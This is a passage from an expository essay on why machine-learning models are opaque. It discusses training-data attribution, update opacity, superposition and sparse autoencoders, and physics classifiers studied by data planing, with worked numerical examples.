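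A programmer who changes a simulation by hand can record the reason for the change, whereas even a complete training record contains no reason beyond the slope of the loss. Complete records would therefore end training-opacity in a small model, but they would not give a large model the kind of documentation the ATLAS physicists relied on.

### Experiments on the training process

Researchers can also study training without following every step. Boge and Grünke describe an experiment by Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), who tracked how much information each hidden layer carried about the input and about the correct output. Their measure was *mutual information*:

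I(v; w) = Σ p(v, w) log₂ [p(v, w) / (p(v) p(w))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values of two quantities, v and w, and gives the average number of bits that knowing one provides about the other. If the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is yes half the time, a layer whose state always determines the answer carries one bit about it, and a layer unrelated to the answer carries none.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks with one to seven hidden layers on patterns of 12 points on a sphere, each on or off, which makes 4,096 possible inputs. They repeated the training from 50 random starting points and found two phases. The layers gained information about the correct output in a short first phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. Boge and Grünke interpret this loss as discarding detail that the task did not require. Extra layers also made training faster.

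Boge and Grünke take this as evidence that people can overcome the opacity induced by the method. The finding is less general than it first appeared, since Saxe and colleagues showed in 2019 that it depends critically on which nonlinear step the network uses. And while phases that recur from many starting points explain something about how such networks learn, they don't explain why a particular network ended up with its particular parameters.

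General knowledge of this sort may be enough for physicists, though. Boge and Grünke compare a network to a detector component that ATLAS installed in 2014. By comparing data from 2015 with simulations, physicists mapped the material in the component, down to the positions of small capacitors, which reduced the uncertainty in later measurements. A research group can likewise treat a network as an instrument and investigate its behaviour until the group knows how far to trust the outputs.

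### Tracing outputs to training examples

Søgaard describes two ways to explain a model's output, by features of the input or by past training data. Similarly, in Søgaard's comparison, a doctor can justify a diagnosis by pointing to a patch on an X-ray, or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had the disease. Methods that explain an output by training data are called *training-data attribution*, and they estimate how much each training example contributed to that output.

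The most direct way to test whether a training example affected an output is to remove the example, train again and see whether the output changes. In the perceptron trained on A and then B, removing A reverses the output for (1, −2), from +1 to −1, and removing B changes nothing. In the perceptron trained on B and then A, removing B reverses the output and removing A changes nothing. Each example therefore affects the output of only one of the two models, although both learned from the same data.

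Søgaard describes this effect in full-sized networks. Two networks with different random starting parameters will respond to different examples even if they receive the same data in the same order, because an example changes a network only to the extent that the network currently gets it wrong. He gives this as a reason attributions are generally unreliable and hard to evaluate.

The question of which example was responsible can be about one finished model or about the models that a procedure tends to produce from a dataset. For a single perceptron with a known training history, the answer is definite. Averaged over both training orders, A and B are equally important, which is also correct but describes neither model. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong if one estimates the effect on a particular model and the other estimates an average over many training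 runs.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation, because removing each example in turn requires as many new training runs as there are examples. One of the particle-physics networks that Boge and Grünke discuss learned from 2.6 million simulated collisions, so the direct method would require training it 2.6 million more times. Practical methods have to estimate the effect of a removal without retraining, but checking those estimates still requires it. Even an exact attribution would leave much of the model unexplained. A user who knows that A was decisive knows where the perceptron's answer came from, but has to look at the weights to learn that the model ignores the second number.

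### A network that nobody trained

Søgaard argues that inference-opacity cannot depend on how a network came about. Training usually starts from random parameters. Suppose one network reaches certain parameters after training on a large dataset, and a second, which has never processed any data, receives exactly the same parameters by chance when the computer draws its starting values. Since the two networks are identical, an expert will find them equally easy or hard to understand.

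Such a coincidence is extremely unlikely in a large network, but not in a small one. The first exclusive-or network has nine parameters, each a whole number from −2 to 2. A computer picking each parameter at random from those five values would produce exactly that network about once in two million tries (5⁹ = 1,953,125). Its hidden unit that cancels the double count would work in the same way, and a reader could find it by the same reasoning.

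The argument refutes the view that training itself makes a finished model hard to read, but knowing a model's history can still help people interpret it. Someone who knows that a network reached a low loss on images of tumours has a reason to look for parts that respond to tumours, while someone who found an identical network by chance would not know where to begin. The definition of inference-opacity excludes this help because it covers only what experts can say on inspection.

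The argument is also compatible with training being a *cause* of opacity. Almost all random parameter settings of a large network are useless. Training finds the rare ones that work, whether or not anyone could describe what they do. Without training, engineers would mostly use programs that someone knew how to write. Training can therefore explain why so many opaque models are in use, although the opacity of each model lies in its parameters and architecture.

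### Models that change while people use them

Many learned models receive further training after people start relying on them. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that this creates *update opacity*, meaning that experts cannot tell by inspection why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

The usual reason for an update is *dataset shift*, a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it now receives. This can happen when a hospital replaces its record-keeping software or when wealthier patients move into its area. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. After an update, a second patient arrives whose symptoms and history are the same in all relevant respects, and the system gives a different diagnosis. The doctor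 cannot assume the newer diagnosis is better, because an update that improves a model on average can make it worse in some cases. Two hospitals that update their copies separately on local data can also end up with systems that give different diagnoses for the same patient.

Users learn from experience when to rely on a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues in which the joint performance of people and a model fell sharply after updates and recovered only as users adjusted.

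Hatherley classes update opacity as a kind of inference-opacity, and the perceptron example supports this. The model with weights (1, 0) misclassifies a new example, the input (1, −2) labelled −1, so the update changes the weights to (0, 2). Example A then produces a tie, which leads to a second update. The new weights, (1, 2), classify all three examples correctly. The output for the input (3, −2) has changed from +1 to −1. This change is easy to explain because the old model gave the second number no weight, while the new one gives it twice the weight of the first. Updating produces opacity only when at least one version of the model is already too hard to interpret.

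Unexplained changes also occur outside learned models. Hatherley mentions the guidance on protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed often and without clear reasons, leaving many doctors confused and distrustful. He replies that people can answer questions about why their advice has changed, and that small updates can drastically alter a learned model. Ordinary software falls between human advice and learned models. Programmers can compare two versions line by line and read the notes on each change, whereas two large networks may differ slightly in every parameter, with no notes to explain the changes.

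One remedy Hatherley considers is a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version is right in 90 cases out of 100, and the new one is right in 81 of those and in all 10 of the others. Accuracy rises from 90 to 91 per cent, but the compatibility score is 81/90, or 0.9, because the new version is wrong in nine cases where users had correctly learned to trust the old one. Developers can use the score to limit surprises, but it does not explain any particular change. Hatherley also proposes explanations that compare two versions directly, but expects them to be approximations that could make users overconfident.

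### Whether scientists lose control

If no one writes the rule, scientists might seem to have handed part of their work to something they cannot supervise. Humphreys argued in his later writings that computational methods push people away from the centre of science. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti restates this worry as a loss of *epistemic control*, which has two conditions that can each be met to different degrees. The *tracking* condition requires a method to respond to the standards that the relevant scientists accept. The *tracing* condition requires at least one scientist to be able to follow, in the terms of the discipline, how the method reaches its result. Biologists who copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction meet both conditions because they can check each stage against accepted benchmarks.

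Ratti grants that deep networks can weaken this control. In psychiatry, researchers used to choose measurements, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex, as a model's inputs. A deep network can construct its own inputs from raw brain images, and psychiatrists may be unable to tell whether these correspond to anything in their field.

But he argues that the damage depends on the researchers' goal. Cancer researchers who want to explain how a tumour develops need to know how the parts of a model relate to genes and processes in the cell, and they cannot learn this from a large model. If they only want to sort tumours into molecular types, they can check the results against clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how the model produced them.

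Ratti also points to the many decisions that people make in building a model. One is how to measure success. *Precision* is the share of a model's positive results that are correct, and *recall* is the share of true cases that it finds. A common score combines them:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The number β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. Suppose one tumour classifier has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and another has the reverse. With β = 2, the second scores higher, 0.82 to 0.64. With β = 0.5, the first scores higher by the same margin. People have to choose β by deciding whether a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm.

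Ratti concludes that scientists have only partial control, because their tools also influence them. Molecular biologists have traditionally wanted to explain mechanisms, but models that are good at classification encourage them to pursue classification instead.

This is a better answer to Humphreys's claim about who directs research than to the complaint about opacity. Someone who chooses the perceptron's examples, their order and its starting weights fully determines the result and can calculate it in advance, without having written the rule. The same choices, together with a fixed sequence of random numbers, would in principle determine the parameters of a large network. The person who made them would fully control the training but might still have no idea what any of the parameters did.

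## Parameters without assigned meanings

A person who writes an equation or a program usually decides what its symbols stand for. Gradient descent makes no such decision about the parameters it adjusts, and some philosophers think networks are opaque for this reason. Boge describes the difference by comparing a network with the textbook equation for a damped oscillator:

d²X/dt² + γ dX/dt + ω²X = 0

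If the oscillator is a mass on a spring, X is the position of the mass, t is time, γ (gamma) measures friction, and ω (omega) sets how fast the mass would oscillate without friction. The same equation can describe the concentration of a chemical or the size of a population, with new meanings for the symbols. Because the symbols have known meanings, a physicist who installs a stiffer spring knows that ω must rise and can predict the new motion without collecting new data.

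A network with one hidden layer computes w · max(0, Wx + b) + c, where W and w contain the weights, and b and c the biases. A network of this form that computes exclusive-or could describe two sentences of which exactly one is true, or two diodes in a circuit. The inputs and output mean different things in these two uses, but the weights and biases have no assigned meaning in either. Boge calls a model *c-instrumental* (instrumental because it lacks content) if it can predict well without most elements of its formula having a meaning.

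A model can be unrealistic without being c-instrumental. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, black and white dots move around a board according to preferences about their neighbours. Real neighbourhoods are far more complicated, but every element of the model stands for something, so the model can suggest how mild preferences might divide a city.

Besides networks, Boge counts as c-instrumental statistical models that no rich theory supports and, on some readings, formulas such as Rydberg's, a more general version of Balmer's formula for spectral lines. C-instrumentality is therefore not specific to learned models. Boge uses it mainly to explain why a network may predict a phenomenon without explaining it, and he treats opacity as a separate problem.

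### Meanings found after training

A referee of Boge's paper objected that people can discover meanings later. In networks that classify images, particular units respond to edges or hues, and much technical research aims to identify such associations. The trained network might then contain its own model of patterns in the data, which people could learn to read. Boge replies that models are tools that conscious agents use, and he doubts that present networks are such agents. In his view, the internal model does not exist unless the scientists deliberately built it, and speaking of one is a metaphor for the fact that interpreting a network can help scientists think of new models.

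This reply concerns what counts as a model and does not settle whether the network is opaque. A forester can identify dry years from tree rings, even though nobody assigned meanings to the rings. Similarly, suppose a unit responds whenever an image contains an edge, and removing the unit makes the network worse at detecting edges. Both facts are true whether or not the unit is part of anyone's model.

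Søgaard argues more directly that a model is not opaque just because its parameters lack assigned meanings. He tests whether a property is sufficient for opacity by adding it to a model that people understand, such as a small decision tree. If the tree stays understandable, the property is not sufficient. He compares hidden units to *latent variables*, which scientists infer without observing them directly, and to compound quantities such as momentum, which is mass times velocity, where mass is itself volume times density. A small tree with a node that tests mass is no harder to follow than one that tests only measured quantities. Clustering methods also produce groups that need not match any category in the world, and researchers usually consider these methods transparent.

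Mass is an easy example because it already has a name, but the argument also applies to quantities without names. A hidden unit might compute max(0, 2 × age − weight), for example. No familiar concept matches this, but a reader can tell that the unit responds to people whose weight in kilograms is less than twice their age in years. Søgaard accepts that a combination of very many inputs could be impossible for any reader to interpret, but he attributes this to its size.

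In all these examples, each unit stands for one thing, even if that thing is unfamiliar. But many units in real networks are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so no single label would fit them.

### Three features in two units

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies one explanation of polysemantic units. It treats a *feature*, a property of the input that the model uses, as a direction in the space of a layer's possible states. For example, the state of a layer with two units is a point on a plane, with one coordinate for each unit. The explanation, called *superposition*, is that a layer stores more features than it has units. Their directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so the features partly overlap.

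Their test network compresses a list of features, x, into a smaller number of hidden units, h, and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU is max(0, z), the nonlinear step in the exclusive-or networks. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the network uses the same weights to store the features and to read them. The loss is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

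For example, a network might represent three features with two hidden units and all biases at zero. The features could have directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), where 0.87 is rounded. To read a feature, the network multiplies the hidden state by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results. The total is 1 when the hidden state is the feature's own direction and −0.5 when it is either of the other two.

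| Features present | Hidden units | Readout before ReLU | Readout after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Feature 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Features 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is present, the ReLU removes the interference and the network recovers the feature exactly. When two are present, it recovers each at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the network cannot distinguish this input from an empty one.

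The first hidden unit has the value 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the other two, so no single feature explains its behaviour. Rotating all three feature directions by the same angle would change every hidden value without changing any output. Such a rotation could mix two features across two units even without superposition, so a polysemantic unit is not proof that a layer stores more features than it has units.

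### When sharing units pays

Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and has the value 1 when present. A network without superposition could represent two features with one unit each and leave out the third. Its best constant output for the third is p, which gives an average squared error of p(1 − p).

The network with three directions makes no error unless at least two features are present. Exactly two are present with probability 3p²(1 − p), and the squared error is then ½. All three are present with probability p³, for an error of 3. The average is:

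½ × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p²(1 + p)

This is less than p(1 − p) whenever p is below one third. If each feature is present 1% of the time, superposition makes the average error about 65 times smaller. If each is present half the time, superposition increases the average error from 0.25 to 0.56.

Elhage and colleagues describe this as a balance between the benefit of representing another feature and the harm from interference. In a linear network, which has no ReLU, interference causes errors even when only one feature is present, and the network never gains by storing more features than it has units. In their experiments with five features and two units, a network with a ReLU stored only the two most important features when features were usually present. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in pairs with opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five,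 in the shape of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if they have length 1, one feature produces a positive reading of about 0.31 for each neighbour. The ReLU removes this reading only if a negative bias first brings it to zero or below.

Larger layers have room for many more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of units. Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks that compute absolute values while their features are in superposition, so networks can use superposition for computation as well as storage. They suggest that an ordinary network may work like a noisy version of a much larger one in which every feature has its own unit. But they chose the features of their small networks, and they say it is very unclear how far the results apply to real networks.

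### Decoding with sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, people who want to interpret a network need to find the directions. The most popular tool for this, the *sparse autoencoder*, is itself a small learned model. Researchers run the original network on many inputs, record the states h of one layer, and train the autoencoder to rebuild each state from a few items in a large dictionary of directions:

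z = ReLU(Ah + a), ĥ = Dz + d

Here z is a list of strengths, one for each dictionary item, or *latent*. The columns of D are the directions, ĥ is the rebuilt state, and A, a and d contain the remaining parameters. A standard loss, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give as an average over many states, is:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' strengths, weighted by λ (lambda), and it favours using few latents. A variant called TopK instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero.

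An autoencoder with three latents could decode single features in the three-feature network by learning the three directions. But when features 1 and 2 occur together, the state is (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. Reconstructing it from the two true directions takes two latents at strength 1 and adds 2λ to the loss, while a spare latent pointing at the state would add only λ. If the pair is common enough, a latent for the combination lowers the loss, even though the network stores two separate features.

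Similar problems occur in practice. For example, a latent for words that start with L may stay inactive for "lion" because another latent already represents that word (Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). Sharkey, Batson and colleagues conclude from such cases that sparsity may be a poor proxy for interpretability (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review).

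Sparse autoencoders have nevertheless found latents that people can describe. Early work on small language models found latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and later projects applied the method to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Sharkey and colleagues report that one latent tracked a property in a standard language test more accurately than the test's official labels did. The latents found depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on a model's general training text usually lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had them.

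Much of what the network uses can be missing from the reconstruction. To measure this, researchers replace a layer's states with the rebuilt ones and see how much worse the network performs. Sharkey and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4, run with an autoencoder of 16 million latents, predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The errors are partly predictable from the original states, which suggests that the autoencoders systematically miss some structure. More latents would reduce the error, but in the extreme case each data point would have its own latent, and the dictionary would explain nothing.

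### Testing a decoder against known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 features were present at a time, and some appeared much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three almost none, so recovery is possible in some conditions. But a good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

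They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts random. In one version the dictionary directions never changed from their random starting values, and in another they could move only a limited distance. These constrained autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones on standard tests. On one test, which measures how well a description of a latent predicts when it is active, they scored 0.87 and ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90.

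The version with limited movement is a less strict control than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. A direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to it under this rule, so training can still change it substantially. The experiments show that the usual scores are not enough to establish that a decoding is correct. They do not show how many of the ordinary autoencoders' latents correspond to something the network uses.

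### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If a network had one correct list of features and autoencoders could find it, two autoencoders trained on the same states should agree. Paulo and Belrose tested this by changing only the *seed*, the number that determines the random starting parameters. They counted a latent as shared if two measures both matched it to the same latent in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with 131,000 latents each, trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of them. Autoencoders trained on a smaller model, Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent, and with nine seeds about 35 per cent of latents still occurred in only one autoencoder. Many of the unshared latents had good descriptions, so a latent can be easy to describe without being reproducible. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder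 is a useful way to divide up the network's states but does not list all the features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined the disagreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent reappeared in the others. About 52 per cent of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 per cent. Autoencoders trained with the older loss, which penalises the sum of the strengths, had almost no unstable latents but reconstructed the states less accurately.

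Removing some of the stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments.

The individual unstable latents differed between runs, but together they covered much the same region of the state space. Gerasimov and colleagues explain this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lie in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a latent for a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different sets of directions can describe the same plane, so the seed can affect the description people get of an unchanged network. The experiment shows that this can happen, though Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it accounts for every unstable latent in a real model.

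Checking that a latent reappears under other random seeds is a better control than checking that it is easy to describe. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random parameters, which had learned nothing. The latents' descriptions could still score well, but few of the latents reappeared. A latent that reappears is therefore better evidence of something in the trained network, though every run could make the same mistake, such as merging features that usually occur together.

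### Whether superposition is necessary

Neural networks do not have to use superposition. In the three-feature example, a third hidden unit would allow each feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others. Superposition is worthwhile when a network has more useful features than units and each feature is rare. Large networks trained on text or images probably meet these conditions, since most of the things a model could usefully represent are absent from most passages and pictures.

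Training choices can also affect the degree of superposition, even between networks with the same architecture and data. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes toy networks trained on 1,000 features with varying amounts of *weight decay*, a setting that normally pulls weights towards zero during training. Changing the weight decay changed how many features the networks represented, and the pattern was similar for several layer sizes.

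Researchers have tried to train networks whose units are easier to interpret, for instance by letting only a few units be active at once or by dividing the network into many specialised parts. Superposition is avoidable in principle, but Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many such networks had performed worse than ordinary ones and that some superposition had remained. They also leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is true of real networks or only a useful working assumption. Sparse autoencoders depend on the further assumption that features are directions, but some networks appear to represent some things in other ways.

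### Compressed codes in ordinary software

Superposition does not require training either, since a person can write the three directions in the example by hand. Programmers use a similar trick in the *Bloom filter*, a compact record of items such as the web addresses a program has already visited. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. Fixed formulas assign each item a few positions in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1 when it stores the item. To look up an item, the program checks whether all its bits are 1.

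Different items can share bits, so a single bit has no meaning of its own. Sharing also causes errors when the filter is crowded. If the row has 1,000 bits and each item uses three positions, a filter with 20 items falsely matches a new item about twice in 10,000 checks. With 500 items, it does so almost half the time. As in the three-feature network, sharing works well only if few things are present at once.

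But programmers can understand a Bloom filter, because the formulas that assign the positions are in the code. They can calculate which bits belong to any address and how often the filter will give a wrong answer. They can understand a compressed file for the same reason. Its individual bits mean little by themselves, but someone wrote the program that restores the original.

*Compressed sensing* is a method for recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has components when most components are zero. Elhage and colleagues point out that it is closely related to superposition. In compressed sensing, engineers also normally know the code, that is, how each measurement combines the components, and have to find only the components' values. A sparse autoencoder has to find both the directions and their strengths from the layer's states alone, which helps explain why different seeds can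 give different results.

The later layers of a network can use features in superposition without any such autoencoder, because their weights already pick out the combinations they need. But nobody wrote down what the features are or which weights read which feature. This lack of a written code distinguishes trained networks from Bloom filters, but not from brains. Brains also contain cells that respond to several kinds of features, as Sharkey and colleagues note, and neuroscientists have no written code for them either.

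## Patterns in the data that nobody named

A person can know every weight in a network without recognising the pattern that the network uses. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, illustrate this with red and blue points that a circle separates. They train a network with one hidden layer of ten units on the points' coordinates, and it learns a roughly circular boundary, though no part of it contains the formula for a circle. If the units use max(0, z), the boundary consists of straight segments. Someone who calculated every segment would still have to recognise the shape they form, which a plot makes easy with two inputs but not with twenty.

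Boge calls this problem *what-opacity*, meaning that we don't know what in the data the network has learned to use. He argues that, unlike how-opacity, it has no counterpart in simulations or other traditional scientific models.

### Starting from the target or from the data

Boge begins with the order in which scientists work. People who build a climate simulation start with an idea of how the climate works, such as how air, heat and water interact. They express this idea in equations and code, and the code produces hypothetical data. Training a network starts with data instead. Scientists decide what the inputs and outputs mean, and training finds a function that connects them. Any link between this function and the process that generated the data has to come after training.

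A learned function may predict well by using complicated combinations of its inputs that nobody specified. Boge argues that these combinations are epistemically relevant in Humphreys's sense, because they explain why the predictions succeed and are the best clue to the process behind the data. Scientists who do not know them therefore lack relevant knowledge, even if they can follow every calculation. In a simulation, by contrast, the algorithm contains all the information about why certain starting values lead to certain results.

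The parameters of a trained network contain all the information about why an input leads to an output, just as the rules of a simulation do. The difference is that people wrote the simulation's rules in terms they understood. Written rules can still have unexpected results. Schelling's model, for example, produces segregated neighbourhoods although none of its rules mentions them. But anyone can state the rules that produced that result, whereas people cannot state the rules a network has learned.

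### Deep networks and raw measurements

Boge's main evidence comes from particle physics. Physicists often identify a short-lived particle by its *invariant mass*, which they reconstruct from the particles it decays into. For two decay products, in units where the speed of light is 1, the formula is:

m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²

E is energy and p is momentum, which has a direction. Suppose a particle decays into an electron and a positron, each with an energy of 500 GeV (gigaelectronvolts). At such energies, their masses hardly matter. If they fly apart in opposite directions, their momenta cancel and the original particle's mass, m, is 1,000 GeV. If they fly off at right angles, m is about 707 GeV. No single measurement gives the mass, so a classifier that receives only the individual measurements has to combine them nonlinearly to find it.

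In *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014) tested how well different classifiers distinguish simulated collisions that produce hypothetical heavy Higgs bosons from simulated background collisions that leave the same visible particles. The classifiers received 21 low-level features, such as momenta and angles, or seven high-level features, which were invariant masses that physicists had chosen, or both. The researchers compared a deep network with five hidden layers to a network with one hidden layer and to *boosted decision trees*, a method that builds many small trees in succession, gives more weight to the events that earlier trees got wrong, and averages the results. They used 2.6 million training events to choose the deep network's settings and tested the classifiers on 500,000 other events. A second task involved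 supersymmetric particles, hypothetical partners of known particles.

The score is the *AUC*, the probability that a classifier ranks a random signal event above a random background event. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1.

| Task and classifier | Low-level features | High-level features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs, boosted trees | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Higgs, shallow network | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
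| Higgs, deep network | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |
| Supersymmetry, boosted trees | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Supersymmetry, shallow network | 0.867 | 0.863 | 0.875 |
| Supersymmetry, deep network | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.876 |

On the Higgs task, the deep network gained almost nothing from receiving the masses in addition to the raw measurements. Baldi and colleagues conclude that deep networks automatically discover the insight in the high-level features. For a sample with 100 signal events and about 1,000 background events, the deep network with raw measurements alone reached an expected discovery significance of 4.9 standard deviations, compared with 3.7 for the shallow network with all the features.

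The deep network scored 0.880 on the raw measurements and 0.800 on the masses, a comparison that reveals more about what-opacity. The raw measurements must contain useful information that the seven masses leave out, and the deep network used some of it. Baldi and colleagues looked for this information by examining which events the network selected when it rejected 90 per cent of the background. Like the shallow network, it chose events near the masses expected for the signal, but it also kept events far from them. Baldi and colleagues suggest that it had found other ways to separate signal from background, but they do not say what these were.

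The scores do not show that any hidden unit computes a mass. When Baldi and colleagues trained networks to calculate the seven masses, the shallow network did nearly as well as the deep one, with an average squared error of 0.089 against 0.082. The shallow network could therefore approximate the masses fairly well when trained to do so, but it used the same information less well when trained only to classify.

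Boge says that the other methods' results depended heavily on which features they received. That is true of the Higgs task but much less so of the supersymmetry task, where the shallow network's score rose only from 0.867 to 0.875 when it received both raw measurements and the high-level features that physicists chose. Boosted trees also did better on that task with raw measurements than with the high-level features, so they too must have used information that those features did not capture.

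### Removing one variable at a time

Chang and colleagues proposed a method called *data planing*, after the carpenter's tool, for finding out which physical quantities a classifier depends on. Physicists choose a variable, such as invariant mass, and give each event a weight inversely proportional to how common its value is. Suppose 100 signal events fall into three mass ranges as 10, 80 and 10, and 100 background events as 60, 30 and 10. In the middle range, each of the 80 signal events gets a weight of 1/80 and each of the 30 background events gets 1/30. The other ranges are weighted the same way. Signal and background then each have a total weight of 1 in every range, so the mass range alone no longer helps to tell them apart. The physicists train a new network on the weighted data and measure how far its score falls.

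They applied the method to a million simulated collisions for each of three intermediate particles: the photon, which supplied the background, and two versions of a hypothetical heavy particle, the Z′ boson, with a mass of 1,000 GeV. Each boson decayed into an electron and a positron. The deep networks had three hidden layers of 50 units, and the linear networks used for comparison had no hidden layer.

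One version of the boson interacts equally with left-handed and right-handed particles, where handedness describes how a particle's spin relates to its motion. For this version, only the mass distinguishes signal from background. The deep network had an AUC of 0.989 with or without the mass as an input. The linear network scored 0.746 without the mass and 0.939 with it. After planing by mass, the deep network scored 0.494 and the linear one 0.506, both no better than guessing.

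The other version interacts only with left-handed particles, which also affects the directions in which the electron and positron travel. Planing by mass left the linear network with a score of 0.627, so some useful information remained. Chang and colleagues compared the distributions and found that the electron usually travelled more nearly along the beam than the positron did. They expressed this as a difference in *rapidity*, a measure of motion along the beam, and its correlation with the linear network's output was 0.90. Planing by both mass and rapidity difference reduced the scores to 0.524 for the linear network and 0.532 for the deep one. They could not tell whether the small remainder came from physics or from noise in the weights.

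*Learning Multivariate New Physics* (2019) supports the result for mass with a different method. It describes a network that received the momenta and directions of two muons, but not their invariant mass. Physicists already knew to plot what the network had learned against the mass, which let them see the peak that a new particle would produce.

Planing depends on the same knowledge, because someone has to propose the variable. Chang and colleagues expect this choice to become harder as the number of dimensions grows. A lower score after planing shows that the variable, or something related to it, was useful, because planing by one variable also removes information from others correlated with it. *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers* (2019) reports that planing jets (narrow sprays of particles) by mass greatly reduced the power of one other input feature to separate signal from background, although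 it did not weaken every feature.

Planing also reveals less about individual models than its name suggests, because each test trains a *new* network. The method assumes that a deep enough network with enough training uses all the available information, so it measures what a good network can learn from the data. If the score falls to 0.5, any successful classifier must have used the removed information in some form. If the score falls only partway, two networks with the same high score before planing could have relied on different quantities.

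### Attribution in protein prediction

Boge's example from biology is a 2020 study by Senior and colleagues, whose network predicted distances between amino acids in a folded protein. To find out how, they used *integrated gradients*, a method that gradually changes a neutral input into the actual one and adds up how much each part of the input contributes to the change in the output. When two amino acids were in direct contact, the most influential parts of the input all lay within or between the *secondary structures*, such as helices, containing one or both of them. The network thus seemed to use information about these structures that was not plainly visible in the input.

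Attribution shows which inputs influenced an output, but not what pattern they form. For example, integrated gradients gives the same result for a function that multiplies two inputs and one that averages them when both inputs are 1 and the neutral input is (0, 0). Both functions output 1, and each input gets a share of one half. But if one input falls to 0, the product falls to 0 and the average only to one half. Senior and colleagues could identify the pattern behind their attributions because biologists already had the concept of secondary structure and could see that the influential parts matched it.

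### Whether there are two dimensions of opacity

Boge wants to show that what-opacity is more than a by-product of how-opacity. He considers two features of a process's opacity independent if people can address them with disjoint sets of variables that refer to different features of the process. He supports this with two studies. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked the information in a network's layers during training, using input patterns that could have stood for almost anything. Chang and colleagues varied which physical quantities were available, and their study did not depend on how the network developed during training.

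The two studies largely satisfy the criterion, though less neatly than Boge suggests. One of Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's measures was the information that a layer carries about the correct output, so their variables also refer to the task. Boge can reply that the task stayed the same throughout. But Chang and colleagues varied the architecture, comparing linear and deep networks to find out whether the remaining information was nonlinear. Their main result for the symmetric boson does not need this comparison, because the deep network's fall from 0.989 to 0.494 is enough. But the studies used different networks for different tasks, so neither shows anyone reducing one kind of opacity in a network while the other stays the same.

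Even if what-opacity is independent, it need not be specific to learned models, because a simulation can also satisfy the criterion. Physicists can test the software components of the ATLAS simulation without changing the physics, or vary the assumed mass of a particle without changing the code. These methods use different variables and answer different questions. Boge therefore has to base the specificity claim on the earlier argument that nobody wrote the network's rule in terms that people understand.

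### Kernel machines and ensembles

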